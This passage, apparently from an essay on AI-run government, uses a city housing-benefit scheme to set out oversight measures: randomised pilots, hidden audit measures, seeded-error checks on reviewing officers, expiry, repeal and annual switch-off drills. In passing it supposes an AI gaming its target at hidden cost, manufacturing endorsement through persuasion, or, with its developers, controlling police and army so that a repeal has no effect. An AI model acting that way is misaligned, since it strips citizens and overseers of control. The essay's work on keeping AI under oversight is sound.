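
Residents would comment on the draft. A nurse with irregular shifts might explain that if the city assessed income every month, she would get nothing after a busy month and be unable to pay rent after a quiet one. The AI would have to change the draft or explain why it hadn't. Campaigners could use AI to send fifty thousand copies of the same complaint, but this wouldn't matter much if the city answered each distinct point once and didn't count comments as votes.

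The city would next run a pilot with 4,000 households. Half, chosen at random, would receive benefits under the new rules, and the rest would stay on the old ones. Suppose that over a year landlords evict 120 of the 2,000 households under the old rules (6%) and 80 of the 2,000 under the new ones (4%). Allowing for chance, the new rules probably reduce the yearly eviction rate by between 0.7 and 3.3 percentage points.

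The council should publish its main measures before the pilot starts, so that nobody can pick the flattering ones afterwards. It could also have an independent auditor check a few measures that the AI was not told about, such as how many children had to change schools. This would help reveal whether the AI had reduced evictions by making something else worse. Even a good pilot could miss effects that appear only at a larger scale. Landlords might not raise rents when 2,000 households get more money, but they might when 20,000 do. The city could detect some of these effects by assigning whole neighbourhoods to the new rules, though it would then need many more households to get an equally precise result.

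The council would then vote on adopting the rules for the whole city. Claimants should have a say because they know most about life under the rules, but taxpayers, who pay for the benefit, are also among the governed. A citywide referendum could let people who have never needed housing benefit outvote everyone who does. It might be better for some of the pilot households to live under each set of rules for six months and then vote by secret ballot on which to keep. The council would publish the result before it voted, and any councillor who voted against that result would have to explain why.

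Once the rules were in force, the AI could apply them to individual claims. Each claimant would get a short explanation of the facts that determined the amount, and could correct any mistakes. An officer with the power to change the decision would hear appeals, and existing payments would continue in the meantime. If Robodebt had worked this way, the government would have had to prove that a debt existed before collecting it.

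Appeals wouldn't show how often the AI was wrong. If it made mistakes in 2% of the 30,000 cases, 600 households would get the wrong amount. If a tenth of them appealed, the city would learn of only 60 mistakes. Hardly anyone would appeal against being paid too much. The city should therefore have staff check a random sample as well. In 1,000 cases they would expect to find about 20 mistakes, enough to show that the true rate was roughly 1% to 3%.

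The city would also need to check the officers, who might start approving whatever the AI decided. The city could mix 50 decisions it knew to be wrong into the ones they review. If they caught only 20, they would probably be missing more than half of the AI's real mistakes too, if those were about as hard to spot.

The rules would expire after three years unless the council renewed them. An expiry date is useful only if the council can realistically let it pass. If 30,000 households would lose their benefits when the rules expired, councillors would renew almost any rules. The law should therefore bring back the old rules automatically, and the city would need staff who still knew how to apply them. Staff could decide the claims of 1,500 households, 5% of the total, without AI. The city could compare their decisions with the AI's, and they could train other staff if the city had to go back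 to the old rules.

The council should also be able to repeal the rules by a simple majority at any time. To make this practical, the city must own its records and be able to move them to another system, because a contractor who kept them could make leaving very expensive. The AI should have no say over repeal, and the council should be able to hear evidence about repeal from people who don't depend on the AI or its supplier.

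### What the subjects-only view permits

Someone who thinks the governed merely have the best evidence about their government could accept every part of this plan, and might accept much more automation. They would want the nurse's complaint to reach whoever writes the rules, and claimants to keep reporting how the rules affect them. They could even accept an AI that set the objective, if it responded well to these reports. Their only special reason to require a vote would be that people might stop speaking up if nobody had to listen. They should also welcome the auditor, since claimants can't see the city's total spending or compare eviction rates.

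If the governed have the right to decide, the votes on the objective, adoption, renewal and repeal are essential. The AI can write the draft, but claimants may reject it even if the pilot shows that they would be better off. People could also vote to delegate much more than housing benefit, as long as they could reverse the decision. A permanent handover is much harder to justify on this view. Today's voters can give up their own say, but Hume's argument about ancient agreements implies that they can't give up the say of people born later.

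If a government is good only because the governed endorse it, nobody could call the AI's rules good until claimants had endorsed them, however the rules affected evictions. The pilot could still help claimants decide whether to do so. This reading puts the fewest limits on handover. If people sincerely endorsed a permanent AI ruler and kept endorsing it, this reading would give no grounds for criticising the arrangement. Anyone who finds that unacceptable could count only endorsement that the AI did not produce by persuasion, but they would need a way to tell the difference, such as keeping a random group of citizens out of political conversations with it.

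In the housing case, the three readings can support the same procedure for different reasons, but they can lead to different decisions when the evidence and the vote conflict. Suppose the pilot cuts evictions by a third, but 60% of the households that tried both sets of rules vote for the old ones because the new ones require a monthly interview that they find humiliating. If claimants' votes matter only because claimants have the best evidence, the council should treat the vote as a sign that the pilot failed to measure something important, and could still adopt the new rules after weighing it. If claimants have the right to decide, the council should keep the old rules. If claimants' endorsement makes rules good, the old rules are better for them. On any reading, the council could ask the AI for a version without the interview and try again.

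### When review stops working

The housing plan works partly because the rules are fairly simple. Suppose the AI found that it could prevent many more evictions by basing each household's payment on 4,000 facts about its finances, health and neighbourhood. Claimants could no longer tell whether their payment was right. A judge could confirm that the AI had given a reason and answered every comment, but might not be able to tell whether it had left out something important.

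Judges have the same difficulty with human agencies, but they get help from other experts. State Farm, the car insurer that challenged the government's decision about airbags, had its own knowledge of crashes and a financial interest in preventing them. A superintelligence's human opponents might not understand its work well enough to say what it had overlooked. Claimants could use another AI to examine its decisions, which would help if that AI came from a different developer and had no reason to protect the first. But two AIs with similar training might miss the same mistakes.

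The council could instead accept a simpler rule that prevented fewer evictions. If the complicated rule prevented 400 evictions a year and a simple one prevented 380, most councils would probably choose the simple one because claimants could check it. If the simple rule prevented only 100, choosing it would mean that another 300 families lost their homes each year, and many of them might prefer a rule they couldn't follow. The council could still test the complicated rule by comparing groups of households, but no claimant could use the results to show that a particular payment was wrong.

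Dependence also makes the threat to repeal the system much weaker, even though the legal right to repeal it stays the same. Suppose going back to human staff would cost the city £2 million in the first year but £30 million after ten years, when the experienced officers have retired and every other department has built its work around the AI. By then, a council that cares only about money will put up with almost £30 million of harm before it repeals the system. If a company runs the AI, it can raise its price by nearly as much.

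A national government could become dependent on AI much faster if AI also ran the courts, tax collection and police. If officials relied on the AI to predict the effects of shutting it down, they could not easily check a prediction of disaster. And if the AI or its developers controlled enough of the police and army to ignore a repeal, voting for one would have no effect, however well voters understood the choice.

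A city can test how much it depends on the system by switching it off for a week each year and having staff process new claims by hand. Existing payments would continue, so a failed drill would cause delays and some embarrassment. If the staff couldn't cope, the council would know to hire and train people before renewing the rules. A country that had automated its hospitals and power grid would need such a drill more, but holding one could kill people unless the country had kept the ability to run them without AI from the start.
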